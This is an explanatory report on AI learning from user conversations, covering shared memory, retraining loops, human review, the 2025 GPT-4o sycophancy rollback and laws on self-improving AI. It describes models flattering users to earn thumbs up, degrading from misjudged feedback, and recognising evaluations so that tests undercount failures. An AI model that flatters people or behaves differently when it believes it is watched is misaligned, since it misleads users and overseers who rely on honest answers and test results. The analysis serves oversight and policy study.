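A fault in a model released every two months reaches just as many people during the week, but it doesn't become more common. Suppose a fault appears in 2% of answers and each update to the live memory makes it 5% more common. After 33 updates, it would appear in about 10% of answers (2% × 1.05³³). In the model released every two months, it would still appear in 2% when somebody noticed.

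A shared store doesn't update everything at once, so how fast bad notes multiply depends on how often one leads to another. The hospital agent described earlier saved one employee's meaning of "last year". If it used that meaning in a report for someone else and saved a note based on the report, there would be two bad notes. If every bad note led to one more each day, a single note would become 128 after a week. If people usually corrected or deleted bad notes before anyone reused them, the number would shrink.

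### When a model's behavior shapes its next lessons

A model in use helps produce its own training data, so repeated updates don't draw on independent evidence, which makes them riskier. When Composer asks a question instead of editing, users have one fewer edit to judge. When Tab shows no suggestion, the reward is zero whether or not the user would have liked one, so the reward can't reveal that Tab should have shown it.

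In *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026), small language models shopped in a simulated online store by day and trained each night on the attempts that a judge had accepted. When the judge knew whether the purchase had matched the request, the models' score rose from about 13 to about 62 out of 100 within a week and stayed there.

Other judges did worse. One was a separate model that saw the simulated user's reaction but not the result. In three of five runs, it mistook one to three polite goodbyes for satisfaction on the first night. One shopper had written "thank you so much for trying" after the assistant bought nothing. The models that learned from these misjudged conversations scored between 0 and 3 the next day and did not recover. In another set of runs, each model judged its own work and could see the user's reaction. The average score peaked at 52 around day 6, returned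 to its starting level by day 14 and had fallen to 5 after a year.

Wrong lessons explain much of this, but not all of it. Across 97 runs, models that had learned from a larger share of failed attempts tended to end with lower scores (rank correlation −0.81, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship). With a more careful judge, four of five models scored between 53 and 60 for two weeks, but those four had dropped to between 9 and 22 by day 60, even though their lessons were still mostly correct. Kongsilp attributes this decline to having too few lessons.

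Kongsilp's models had at most 1.7 billion weights and attempted only 30 tasks a day, so a few mistakes could dominate what they learned. In Composer's loop, three misread thank-yous would have almost no effect among billions of tokens. A larger batch doesn't help when the same mistake affects every conversation, as it did when Cursor discarded all the broken tool calls. Each of Kongsilp's models also served a single user, so a per-user memory rule would not have prevented any of these collapses.

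### Whether a fast loop repairs itself

In reply to worries about speed, Jackson and colleagues argue that a model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, while real users have work to finish and won't put up with it. Each attempt to game the rewards therefore becomes a bug report, they say, and Cursor can act on it within hours. Nie and colleagues found that when one of Meta's versions got worse on some measure, such as refusing harmless requests, the problem usually faded within a few versions. If a repair takes three versions, users wait about 15 hours at Cursor's pace, 15 weeks at Meta's, and six months with a company that releases every two months.

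This works only when users' reactions reveal the fault and the training system interprets them correctly. More rounds would not have stopped Composer from making broken tool calls, because each round discarded the evidence against them. A person had to notice the problem and change how Cursor calculated the reward, and until then the speed of retraining worked against users.

A company can also undo a bad update quickly even if it learns from users slowly. In June 2025, OpenAI withdrew a new version of o4-mini less than a week after releasing it, because automated monitoring had found that more of its content was being flagged. OpenAI only had to restore the previous version. If Cursor restored Composer to the version from a week earlier, it would lose up to 33 rounds of useful learning along with the fault, though the loop could replace them in another week. The operator of a shared store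 could delete the original bad note in seconds, but would still have to deal with any notes built on it.

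## What do human reviewers and tests catch before a retrained model is released?

A company that retrains a model can examine the new version before releasing it, and hold it back if staff find that it has learned something bad. This is the main reason to treat retraining differently from a live shared memory. How strong that reason is depends on what the reviewers look at and what the tests measure.

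"Human review" can mean several different jobs. The table applies each of them to Ana's conversation about draw_line and plot_line.

| Job | What the person examines | What the person decides | What this means for Ana's correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading chats | One logged conversation | Whether it may go into the training data | It stays in unless the reader finds a reason to exclude the chat |
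| Rating answers | A question and one or more answers | How good each answer is | It survives if the rater knows that plot_line is right |
| Designing rewards | Kinds of evidence, such as ratings, votes and test scores | How much each kind should count in training | It is a tiny part of one kind of evidence |
| Approving a release | Test results and the new model's behavior | Whether users get the new version | Probably nobody looks for it |

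Only the approval can stop a retrained model from being released. People who read chats, rate answers or design rewards influence what the model learns, but they do most of this work before there is a finished version to examine.

### Who reads the chats

The most detailed reporting on this work concerns OpenAI. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) uses leaked internal documents and real prompts to show that hundreds of contractors read ChatGPT conversations, sometimes in full, and rate and criticize the replies. The contractors don't see usernames, but according to *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026), they can see a summary of the user's memories above the prompt. The summary sometimes shows what the person has used ChatGPT for and where they may live. A contractor may therefore see Ana's notes, even though per-user memory keeps them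 away from Ben's assistant.

OpenAI says it tries to remove personal information before the contractors see a chat, but admits that sensitive details can still get through. It warns on its Privacy Filter page that the masking tool, described earlier, can miss uncommon identifiers and may mask too little with little context. The contractors can act as a second filter, as OpenAI asked them to do for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

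Cox asked a person who works with the prompts whether users know that people read their chats, and the person said no. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada created accounts and confirmed that OpenAI does tell new users once that it may review their chats and train on them. The commissioners still concluded that many people were probably unaware of human review when ChatGPT came out.

Anthropic confirmed that it also uses human review to improve its models. Constantin reports that this applies to users who have switched on the relevant setting, and that Anthropic first removes account identifiers. Google has reviewers read some Gemini chats. It is unclear how many people do this work at either company.

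A few hundred people can read only a small part of what users type. If 500 contractors each read 12 conversations an hour for 40 hours a week, they would read 240,000 a week. ChatGPT has more than 900 million weekly users, so even if each had only one conversation a week, the contractors would read about one in 3,750.

A company could still have people read every conversation it trained on if it trained on few enough. At 240,000 conversations a week, reading ten million would take about 42 weeks, which is too slow for a company that releases a model every two months. For Cursor's five-hour loop, reading a billion tokens, or roughly 750 million words, in time would take 10,000 people reading 250 words a minute. In a fast loop, people can check samples and totals, but the model learns most of its lessons from conversations nobody has read.

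### Whether raters judge the answer or the lesson

OpenAI told the Canadian commissioners that its trainers rank answers by their "quality, safety, and relevance", which are all properties of an individual answer. A trainer can pick the better of two replies to Ana's question without having to judge whether everyone who uses the library should get the same reply.

This makes no difference for plot_line, because the new name is right for everybody. It matters when an answer is good only for the person who asked. Suppose the summary above Ana's prompt mentions that she likes long variable names. A rater will reasonably prefer the reply that uses them. If the training example includes the summary, the model can learn to follow preferences in a user's notes. If the example leaves the summary out, the model may learn that long names are better in general and start giving them to Ben too. The rater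 makes the same choice in both cases, so what the model learns from it depends on how engineers assemble the training data.

Raters sometimes apply a decision about what the model should learn, but other people have usually made that decision. In the documents that Cox saw, contractors were training ChatGPT not to present itself as human and to be less sycophantic, or less inclined to flatter people and agree with them. The company had already decided how the assistant should treat every user, and the contractors applied that decision to one reply at a time.

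This arrangement works for lessons that somebody anticipated, but a model can also learn things nobody decided to teach it. If most raters slightly prefer longer answers, the next model will write longer answers, although no rater was asked whether it should. Meta had this kind of problem with emojis and dealt with it partly by changing its instructions to raters.

A company could ask reviewers whether a lesson should apply to everyone. Don-Yehiya and colleagues asked a model that question and had a person check a sample of its answers. The criteria that OpenAI gave the Canadian commissioners don't require reviewers to answer it.

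### How a flattering model passed its tests

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, that had learned to please people at the expense of honesty. The company first published a short account of what happened, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. A few days later it published a longer one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which explains how the update got through the company's review.

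According to the longer account, the new version flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fueled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI acknowledged that this could be a safety problem, because many people ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

The April release was an update to an existing model, GPT-4o. OpenAI had released five major updates to it since May 2024, each involving further training. Staff typically test many small changes separately, combine them into one model and then evaluate the result. The April changes were meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data. One added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings people give in ChatGPT.

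Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while signals that favor agreeable answers give them 0.5 and 0.9. If w is the share of the total reward that comes from the agreeable signals:

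reward for the honest answer = 0.8(1 − w) + 0.5w = 0.8 − 0.3w

reward for the flattering answer = 0.5(1 − w) + 0.9w = 0.5 + 0.4w

The flattering answer gets the higher reward once w is above 3/7, or about 0.43. Suppose three teams each propose a change that would add 0.15 to w. Each change looks safe when tested alone, because the honest answer still gets the higher reward, 0.755 to 0.56. With all three, w is 0.45 and the flattering answer gets the higher reward, 0.68 to 0.665. OpenAI's real training uses more signals than this, and not every change in the April update was a new reward. But the example shows why testing changes separately is not enough. Reading individual chats would not have helped either, because each thumbs up could have been a sincere response to an answer someone liked.

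OpenAI then put the combined model through several kinds of test:

- Offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of prompts, covered mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness.
- Experienced staff spent time talking to the model, in what the company calls "vibe checks".
- Safety evaluations, which could block a release, focused mostly on harm that a malicious user might do directly. The company also tested answers on subjects such as suicide and health.
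- An A/B test gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their votes, their preferences between pairs of answers and how they used the product.

None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy specifically. OpenAI staff had discussed the risk for some time, and some of its researchers were working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but that work was not yet part of the release process.

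The offline results generally looked good, and the people in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but they did not name sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI released the update despite these concerns because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

The A/B test was weaker evidence than it appeared, because OpenAI had trained the model partly to earn thumbs up and then used thumbs up as one measure of whether the training had worked. OpenAI could expect a better score whether or not the votes were a good guide to what helps people. The staff who talked to the model judged it by a different standard, which may be why they noticed something that did not appear in the scores.

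In its first account, OpenAI also said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Someone who asks whether to quit their job may give a thumbs up to an enthusiastic yes and six months later regret having quit. Neither the vote nor a short A/B test would record that regret.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. It didn't announce the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. Staff monitored use and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday they knew something was wrong. Late that night they edited the system prompt to reduce the worst effects quickly. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, and some of them had the faulty version for four or five days.

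Restoring the old weights did not undo everything. Any notes ChatGPT had saved about users during those days were stored outside the weights, so the rollback alone would not have changed them. The conversations and votes from the faulty version were also in OpenAI's logs. Later training on this data without accounting for its source could bring back some of the same behavior. OpenAI does not say in either account what it did with the data.

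Almost everything known about what happened inside the company comes from these two accounts. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), which compares OpenAI's statements with its actions, draws on publicly reported information. The longer account's main point is that people had a chance to stop the update and some reason to, but let it through. This is still fairly credible because it reflects badly on OpenAI.

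### What OpenAI changed afterwards

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to consider blocking a release over faults in a model's behavior, including deception, unreliability and personality problems. It said it would do so based on testers' impressions even when measures such as A/B tests looked good, whereas in April it had released the update despite testers' concerns. It also began adding sycophancy tests to the release process, planned an "alpha" phase in which volunteers could try some updates early, and said it would announce even small updates, with their known limitations.

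OpenAI also planned to rely less on one shared personality in response. It wrote that a single default could not suit 500 million people, and that it was building ways for users to choose between several personalities and adjust ChatGPT's behavior through their own feedback. If Ana likes encouragement and Ben finds it irritating, separate settings can satisfy both, while averaging their votes will displease at least one of them. So for matters of taste, applying each user's feedback only to that user can make a better product, regardless of safety.

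By 2026, OpenAI had more points at which it could stop a model. GPT-6 Astra, released that September, is the clearest example. OpenAI had postponed the release because of what the model could do in cyberattacks, according to The Next Web (2026), and then gave it to a limited set of organizations before most paying users. OpenAI's safety overview for Astra says the model had to pass an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developer intends, before staff could use it. OpenAI also had people inside and outside the company try to get Astra to break its rules, and found this significantly harder than with GPT-5.6 Sol, the model Astra replaced.

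Astra's delay shows that OpenAI will hold back a model for a serious reason, but it is much weaker evidence that the company would now catch a problem like the April 2025 GPT-4o update. Developers know that skill at cyberattacks is dangerous and measure it, whereas nobody had prepared a release test for the update's sycophancy. OpenAI also publishes system cards, which report its safety tests, only for big launches, so outsiders usually learn less about smaller changes like the GPT-4o update.

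Sycophancy was hard to remove. The documents Cox described in September 2026 show contractors still working to reduce it more than a year after the rollback.

### What a fixed checkpoint allows

A checkpoint is easier to test than a model that keeps changing, because its weights are fixed. A team can give it the same 1,000 questions today and next month to learn whether a result was a fluke. The wording of its answers may vary because word selection is partly random, but testers can repeat each question and average the results.

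Testers can also put the same questions to the old version. If the old model fails 20 of 1,000 questions and the new one fails 35, they can look at which answers became worse. OpenAI's comparison of Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol relies on having two fixed models. Outside evaluation also relies on a fixed model. A company can give a checkpoint to independent testers for three weeks, and their report will still describe the released model, provided nobody retrains it in the meantime. If something goes wrong after the release, the company can put the previous checkpoint back, as OpenAI did in April 2025.

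With a live shared memory, Ben's answer depends on the weights and on what the store S contains at that moment. In the previous section's example, one new note can build on another every ten minutes. At that rate, an hour-long test would span six updates, and a three-week evaluation about 3,000. If a question gets a worse answer at the end than at the start, testers who didn't save a copy of the store each time they asked it can't tell whether the model varied by chance or somebody's note changed the answer.

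Frequent retraining also erodes this advantage, even though each version has fixed weights. Cursor runs a set of tests on every checkpoint before releasing it, but if outside testers needed three weeks, they would finish their report about 100 versions later, at one version every five hours. They could still repeat their tests on the old checkpoint, but nobody would be using it.

The checkpoint is only part of what people use, even if it rarely changes. OpenAI observed that the memory stored about a user sometimes made GPT-4o's sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence that memory did so broadly. Testers who gave the model an empty memory would have missed this effect. In this sense, nobody has tested Ana's assistant with her two years of notes, even if the weights have passed every test and none of her notes reaches anyone else.

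### Faults that tests miss

Test designers have to know what to look for. The Canadian investigation gives an example relevant to what users say about each other. OpenAI had measured GPT-4's factual accuracy in nine areas, such as history, mathematics and code, and found it 70% to 80% accurate on average. It had not measured the models' accuracy about individual people, although the press had reported that ChatGPT had falsely accused people of sexual harassment or bribery.

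When the commissioners asked for figures on personal information, OpenAI referred them to an outside study that found an error rate of 3% for ChatGPT. That study measured how often models made things up when summarizing a document in front of them, which is a much easier task. OpenAI also said it had no way to measure whether the models would disclose some kinds of personal information, such as opinions or rumors. Ana might type a rumor about a colleague, and if a retrained model had picked it up, these tests would not have found it. The figures are for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and OpenAI may have better measures now.

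Broad tests can miss a narrow change for a similar reason. In the *LLM Hypnosis* experiments, planted falsehoods hardly affected the models' scores on a general-knowledge test. A tester would have to ask about a specific company to find a false claim about it.

Rare faults are hard to find even with the right test. If a model passes n independent tests without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence level. A model that passes 3,000 tests could therefore still fail in one conversation out of 1,000. If each of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users had one conversation of the tested kind, the model could fail up to 900,000 times a week. OpenAI's monitoring found in a weekend a problem that its tests before release had missed, partly because so many people were using the new version.

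The calculation also assumes that a model behaves the same way in tests as with real users, which may not be true. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on "verbalized metagaming", in which a model's written reasoning considers how someone will grade or reward its answer. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI added warnings to the alignment results that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in every setting, and that readers should also weigh the failures that remained, the signs that Astra was aware of being evaluated, and the limits of monitoring.

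Test results can be very misleading when a model recognizes that it is being tested. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the situations it takes to be real and never in those it recognizes as tests. If it recognizes 80% of the tests, testers will see a failure rate of 0.2%, a fifth of the true figure. If it recognizes all of them, they will see no failures. Training on users' conversations might make tests easier to recognize, since it gives a model more examples of how real people write, but this is speculation.

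OpenAI's revision of the card also clarified which alignment tests the company built after training Astra. A team that has a test during training can adjust the model until it passes without fixing the wider fault the test was meant to reveal. A test built later cannot have guided the training, although a model may still recognize it as a test.

### Testing a shared memory before use

An operator can update a shared memory in reviewed batches instead of live. For example, it can copy the memory store at midnight on Sunday, have people review the copy, test it together with the model and put it into service on Tuesday, while new notes collect separately for the next round. Fixed weights and a fixed store are together as stable as a checkpoint, so testers can repeat their questions, compare the new store with the old one, show both to outsiders and go back to the old one if necessary.

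The pieces of such a process already exist. As described earlier, Anthropic's tool for reorganizing an agent's memory writes a new store that people can inspect and reject, and Wang, Unal and colleagues found that a frozen store of lessons still helped agents with new tasks.

In one respect, a store is easier to review than a model, because a reviewer can read "draw_line is now plot_line" and decide whether everyone should have it. Nobody can tell from a model's weights that it has learned plot_line, and raters of answers seldom have to judge the lesson itself. Testers can also measure a note's effect by running the same tasks with and without it, as Yang and colleagues did with their misleading conventions. To do the same for one conversation in a training set, they would have to train the model again.

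Reading the notes could be manageable even for a very large service. If one in 1,000 of ChatGPT's weekly users contributed a note each week, reviewers would have 900,000 to read. At 20 seconds each, that would take 5,000 hours, a 40-hour week for 125 people. OpenAI already has hundreds of contractors reading chats.

However, 20 seconds is not long enough to check whether a function has a new name, and some misleading notes look fine. The hospital employee's note that "last year" means the past 12 months would probably pass a quick reading. To catch the problem, a reviewer would have to imagine a colleague who means the calendar year, or a tester would have to include that colleague's question. Notes can also conflict, and a store of only 500 notes contains 124,750 pairs to check. Tests of a frozen store would miss unfamiliar and rare faults, just as tests of a model do, and a model that recognizes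 a test will do so regardless of what the store contains.

Review also removes most of a live memory's speed advantage. With a weekly copy and two days for reading and testing, a note would take an average of five and a half days (2 + 7/2) to reach other users, compared with minutes in a live store. That is still far faster than the 90-day average in the earlier retraining example. With review, Ana's correction could reach Ben within a week, after a person had read it and approved it for everyone. Composer's five-hour loop could change how Ben's assistant behaves on the same day, but without anyone having read the conversations it learned from.

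## How have laws and proposals separated scheduled updates from learning in use?

The per-user memory rule classifies learning by who benefits from it. Existing laws mostly use other criteria, such as whether a developer planned a change in advance or how large the change is. American proposals to ban self-improving AI are based on what a system can do.

| Law or proposal | What it covers | Status in December 2026 | What its main line depends on |
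|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | AI for sensitive uses such as hiring and credit scoring | Passed, but the main duties start in December 2027 or August 2028 | Whether the provider planned and assessed the change beforehand |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose rules | Models like those behind ChatGPT and Claude | Duties apply since August 2025 | Whether further training produces a new model |
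| US rules on change control plans | Medical devices | In force | Whether the change fits a plan the regulator has authorized |
| California's SB 53 | Models trained with the most computation | In force since January 2026 | Whether a version is new or "substantially modified" |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same models | Takes effect in January 2027 | Much the same test |
| Sanders–Casar bill | Superintelligence, its "precursors" and advanced AI | Introduced, not passed | A system's abilities and the computation used to train it |
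| Casar's narrower ban | Recursive self-improvement | An idea without a published text | How the bill would define the term |
| ControlAI's *A Narrow Path* | AI development in general | A campaign group's proposal | Whether AI systems improve AI systems |

### The EU AI Act

Under the EU AI Act's definition, an AI system "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". Because of the word "may", the definition covers systems with fixed weights as well as those that keep learning after release.

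The Act's strictest rules apply to systems it classes as high-risk. Before selling one, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. The assessment must be repeated if the system later undergoes a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

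Recital 128 of the EU AI Act, in the explanatory text before the articles, gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples of changes that may require a new assessment. It separately covers systems that continue to "learn", which it describes as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". Under Article 43(4), changes from this learning don't count as a substantial modification if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation.

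The maker of a tool that ranks job applicants for many employers might plan to retrain it every month on recruiters' decisions. If the maker documents what the retraining may change, which tests each version must pass and how far its scores may move, a new version that stays within those limits does not need a new assessment. The same exception would apply if the tool instead wrote lessons to a live store that every employer's copy reads, provided the maker had described that process and its limits. In either case, using the tool to assess people for loans would change its purpose and require a new assessment.

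The phrase "automatically adapting" describes the live store better than the monthly retraining, in which staff produce and release each version. The distinction matters little in practice, because the general definition of a substantial modification also excludes changes the provider planned. The Act therefore permits pooling by either method, and a poorly documented per-user memory could cause more legal trouble than a well-documented shared one.

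Under Article 15(4), providers of high-risk systems that continue to learn must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs. For example, if the hiring tool shows recruiters only the 20 applicants it ranks highest, it gets no data on how the others would have performed. Monthly retraining on the same recruiters' choices would create the same problem, but whether a tool retrained this way "continues to learn" is debatable. A regulator who looked at the whole service would say yes, while one who looked at each fixed version could say no. The broad and narrow senses of pooling differ in the same way.

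The EU AI Act also requires providers to monitor high-risk systems after sale, partly so that they can deal sooner with risks from systems that continue to learn, according to another recital. None of these duties binds providers yet. Most were due to start in August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a July 8 regulation amending the Act, delayed them to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

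Ana's coding assistant is unlikely to be high-risk in any case, but the model behind it comes under the Act's rules for general-purpose models, which have applied to new models since August 2025. These rules barely cover learning in use. In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission said it considers a model's life to begin with its large pre-training run, and any later training by the same provider to be part of the same model. On that reading, Composer remains the same model even if a new checkpoint is released every five hours, as does a model that gets an update like the one that made GPT-4o sycophantic.

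The Commission's guidelines treat a company that adapts someone else's model as the provider of a new model if its changes use more than a third of the computation that went into the original. Suppose the original trained on 15 trillion tokens, each five-hour round of updates uses 5 billion, and computation is proportional to tokens. Each round then uses about 0.03% of the original computation. The company would reach a third after 1,000 rounds, or about seven months, but only if the rounds were counted together.

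Providers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training content, and must state in the Commission's template whether they trained the model on data from users' interactions with it. The summary therefore shows whether pooling through retraining could have happened, but providers don't have to disclose how many conversations they used or what the model learned from them. For a model that keeps training on new data, the Commission expects an updated summary every six months, in which time Cursor's loop would go through about 875 rounds. It expects an update sooner if the new data materially changes the summary.

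The Act also excludes research, testing and development on a system or model before it reaches the market. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended text, shows that this exclusion remains. It is easier to apply to a laboratory that works on a successor for months than to a loop in which the version on the market generates the data for a version that will replace it the same evening. EU data protection law applies to the conversations throughout.

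### Change control plans for medical devices

In a 2019 discussion paper on medical software, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) distinguished "locked" algorithms from adaptive ones, almost exactly as a defender of the narrow sense of pooling would want. A locked algorithm gives the same result each time it receives the same input and does not change with use. An adaptive algorithm changes its behavior through a defined learning process, so the same input may later give a different result. The devices the FDA had authorized by then typically used locked algorithms.

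By this definition, an assistant that reads a live shared store is adaptive even if its weights never change. If Ben asks a question on Monday, Ana's note enters the store, and Ben asks again on Tuesday, he gets a different answer. Per-user memory changes Ana's own answers in the same way. Replacing a model with its successor would count as replacing one locked algorithm with another, if each version stays fixed while people use it. The definition fits chatbots badly in one respect, because they choose words partly at random and can give different answers to the same question without learning anything.

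The FDA's later rules depend much less on this contrast. In December 2022, Congress added section 515C to the main federal law on medical devices, which lets the FDA authorize a predetermined change control plan together with a device. The manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new application for each one, as long as the device stays within its intended use.

The FDA's guidance on predetermined change control plans for AI-enabled medical devices, completed in December 2024, asks for three documents: a description of the planned changes, an assessment of their benefits and risks, and a modification protocol that explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain and test the model, and deliver the update. A company whose software detects eye disease might plan to retrain it on images from new cameras, and promise that each version will find at least 90% of cases in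 a fixed test set. Under that plan, the company could release a version that finds 92% to hospitals if it also meets the plan's other conditions, but not one that finds 88%. Detecting a different disease would require a new application.

The FDA's guidance covers both changes that software makes automatically and changes that staff carry out. The manufacturer must say which kind it intends, and whether a change will be the same on every device or vary by hospital or patient. This second distinction is the closest any of these texts comes to the boundary in the per-user rule. A change learned from one hospital and sent to all the others is pooled learning, while one that stays at a single hospital resembles a separate memory. But the FDA uses the distinction to decide what evidence it needs, and does not forbid shared changes.

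A five-hour loop could in principle satisfy such a plan if every checkpoint passed the agreed tests. It would be harder to follow the FDA's recommendation that a plan be limited to a modest number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. A company can promise to retrain on images from a new camera, but it cannot list what millions of people will teach a general assistant next month. It could describe one kind of lesson, such as corrected function names, and exclude everything else, but that would be much narrower than training on whatever users say.

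These rules apply to medical devices, so they don't cover ordinary chatbots or coding assistants. But they show that a regulator can approve a learning process in advance without treating every resulting version as a new product.

### "Substantially modified" models in California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to frontier models, which it defines as general models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers must publish a transparency report before or when they release a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". Those with annual revenue above $500 million must include a summary of how they assessed catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone build a weapon that could kill more than 50 people.

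SB 53 does not define "substantially modified". Each large developer must explain in its published safety framework how it decides when a model has changed enough to need a new report. A developer that breaks its own framework can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, but it has considerable freedom over what the framework contains.

A five-hour checkpoint could therefore count at one company and not at another. If Composer is large enough to be a frontier model and every checkpoint counted, Cursor would have to produce about 1,750 reports a year. A company in that position has a reason to set a higher threshold for what counts as substantially modified. It also has to decide which earlier version to compare each checkpoint with, because the statute does not specify one. If every round makes a model 0.1% better at some dangerous task, no checkpoint looks substantially modified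 compared with the one before it, but after a year the model is nearly six times as good at the task (1.001¹⁷⁵⁰ ≈ 5.7).

The computation threshold covers gradual change more explicitly, because operations used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the 10²⁶. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token. With 100 billion active weights and 5 billion tokens, one round would use about 3 × 10²¹ operations, and a year of rounds about 5 × 10²⁴, or 5% of the threshold. A live loop could therefore turn a smaller model into a frontier model only if the model was already close to the threshold.

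The law's trigger covers training on users' conversations only when the resulting change is large. The source of the data doesn't matter, so a developer would have the same duties whether its model learned a dangerous skill from licensed textbooks or from users. The update that made GPT-4o flatter people came before the law, but a similar update today might not need a report, since a developer could reasonably base its threshold on catastrophic risks.

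The law's wording fits a live shared memory less well. The trigger concerns a version of a model, and Ana's note changes what the model reads without changing the model. Someone could argue that a model with a large store of shared lessons is in practice a modified version, particularly if the lessons gave it new abilities. A developer could adopt that view in its framework, but the law doesn't clearly require it to.

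New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would bring it closer to California's law, which it did in 2026. The amended act uses much the same trigger for new and substantially modified models, so it leaves the same questions open. It differs more on reporting, giving developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. That deadline could matter for a model updated about every five hours, because about 14 new checkpoints could follow a faulty one in that time.

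### The Sanders–Casar bill

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 in the Senate). According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the bill would ban two forms of superintelligence: systems that outperform people in most domains or tasks, and systems able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. An outline that Sanders and Casar published three weeks before the bill also included systems that "can easily be modified to exhibit" human-level abilities. That phrase could describe a system that acquires those abilities through use.

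The bill's treatment of "precursor" traits matters more for learning from users. Reason quotes the bill as defining a precursor as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, and the bill lists six. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any of them, even inside a company. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that one of the traits is a system's ability to modify its own functions. The sponsors' summary is milder, since Stan describes this ability as a warning sign for regulators to watch for.

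The scope of "modify its own functions" depends on what counts as a function and who modifies it. An assistant that writes a note to a shared store changes its later behavior, so a prosecutor could argue that it has modified itself. The same argument applies to the private note that helps only Ana, because the quoted words do not depend on who benefits. A company could answer that a function is something like writing code or searching files, and that a note about plot_line adds information without changing any function.

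Ordinary retraining fits the phrase less well because the developer's staff modify the model. Composer's loop is in between, because engineers built it but software carries out the updates. It could be called a system that modifies its own functions, but only if Composer and Cursor's training software are treated as one system.

Another listed trait is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. A model could have that capacity without learning from users, or learn from users without having it. But in announcing the bill, the sponsors said that today's models can already "automate research to build smarter AI". If they are right, Reason argues, the bill would outlaw the leading laboratories' current models. Those laboratories would then have no legal model to retrain on conversations or connect to a shared memory. Reason opposes the bill, but this argument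 relies on the sponsors' own description of the technology. The definitions would matter a great deal in court, because the criminal penalties also apply to reckless violations, and Stan reports prison terms of up to 20 years.

The bill would also pause work on advanced AI, which its summary defines as systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has staff and rules. The pause would presumably stop all training of successor models, including training on conversations. It would be much less targeted than the per-user rule, and it might not stop an existing system from filling a shared store, because saving text uses no training operations. Roll Call reports that once the pause ended, companies would submit plans before development and get final approval before public deployment. The department's rules might determine whether each five-hour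 checkpoint needed separate approval. Requiring it would effectively end such loops.

### Narrower bans on self-improvement

Casar has since called for a smaller bill. In November he posted "Ban RSI" (recursive self-improvement) and told an interviewer that a "skinny bill" on the subject could win Republican support. When asked how the ban would work, he pointed to the larger bill, which does not define the term.

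The scope of this ban, or of Khanna's temporary one, would depend on how it defines self-improvement, and current descriptions differ a lot. The *Technical primer* published in November 2026 by the AI Security Institute, the British government's AI testing body, uses the term for full automation of AI research and development, with no human intervention needed. Neither retraining on conversations nor a live shared memory meets that description. At the large developers, people still decide what to research and which results to pursue, and a shared store passes on lessons without building a new model. Cursor's loop automates many steps of a training process that people designed, which is far less than automating the research.

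The Associated Press article *As AI companies get closer to 'recursive self-improvement'* (Fortune, 2026) describes the prospect more loosely, as models "teaching themselves autonomously to be more efficient and capable". A bill that used this journalist's wording could apply much more broadly. An assistant that draws lessons from its own sessions and saves them, whether for everyone or for a single user, arguably teaches itself. Periodic retraining would probably not be covered if people chose the data and approved the release, but Composer's loop would be hard to classify.

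Casar seems concerned about AI that does the work of AI researchers. The day before his post, the evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate, and attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development. Lawmakers writing a ban aimed at that problem would have little reason to mention users' conversations, though loose wording could cover them by accident.

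*A Narrow Path*, a plan that the campaign group ControlAI published in October 2024, goes further. It proposes preventing superintelligence for 20 years, and one of its conditions is that AI systems should not improve AI systems. The plan targets development that accelerates beyond human control, but read literally, the condition could apply to much ordinary fine-tuning. A model that scores an assistant's answers during training is helping to improve another AI system, and in self-distillation a model helps to improve itself. The condition would not apply if the successor model learned from an answer that a person had written by hand.

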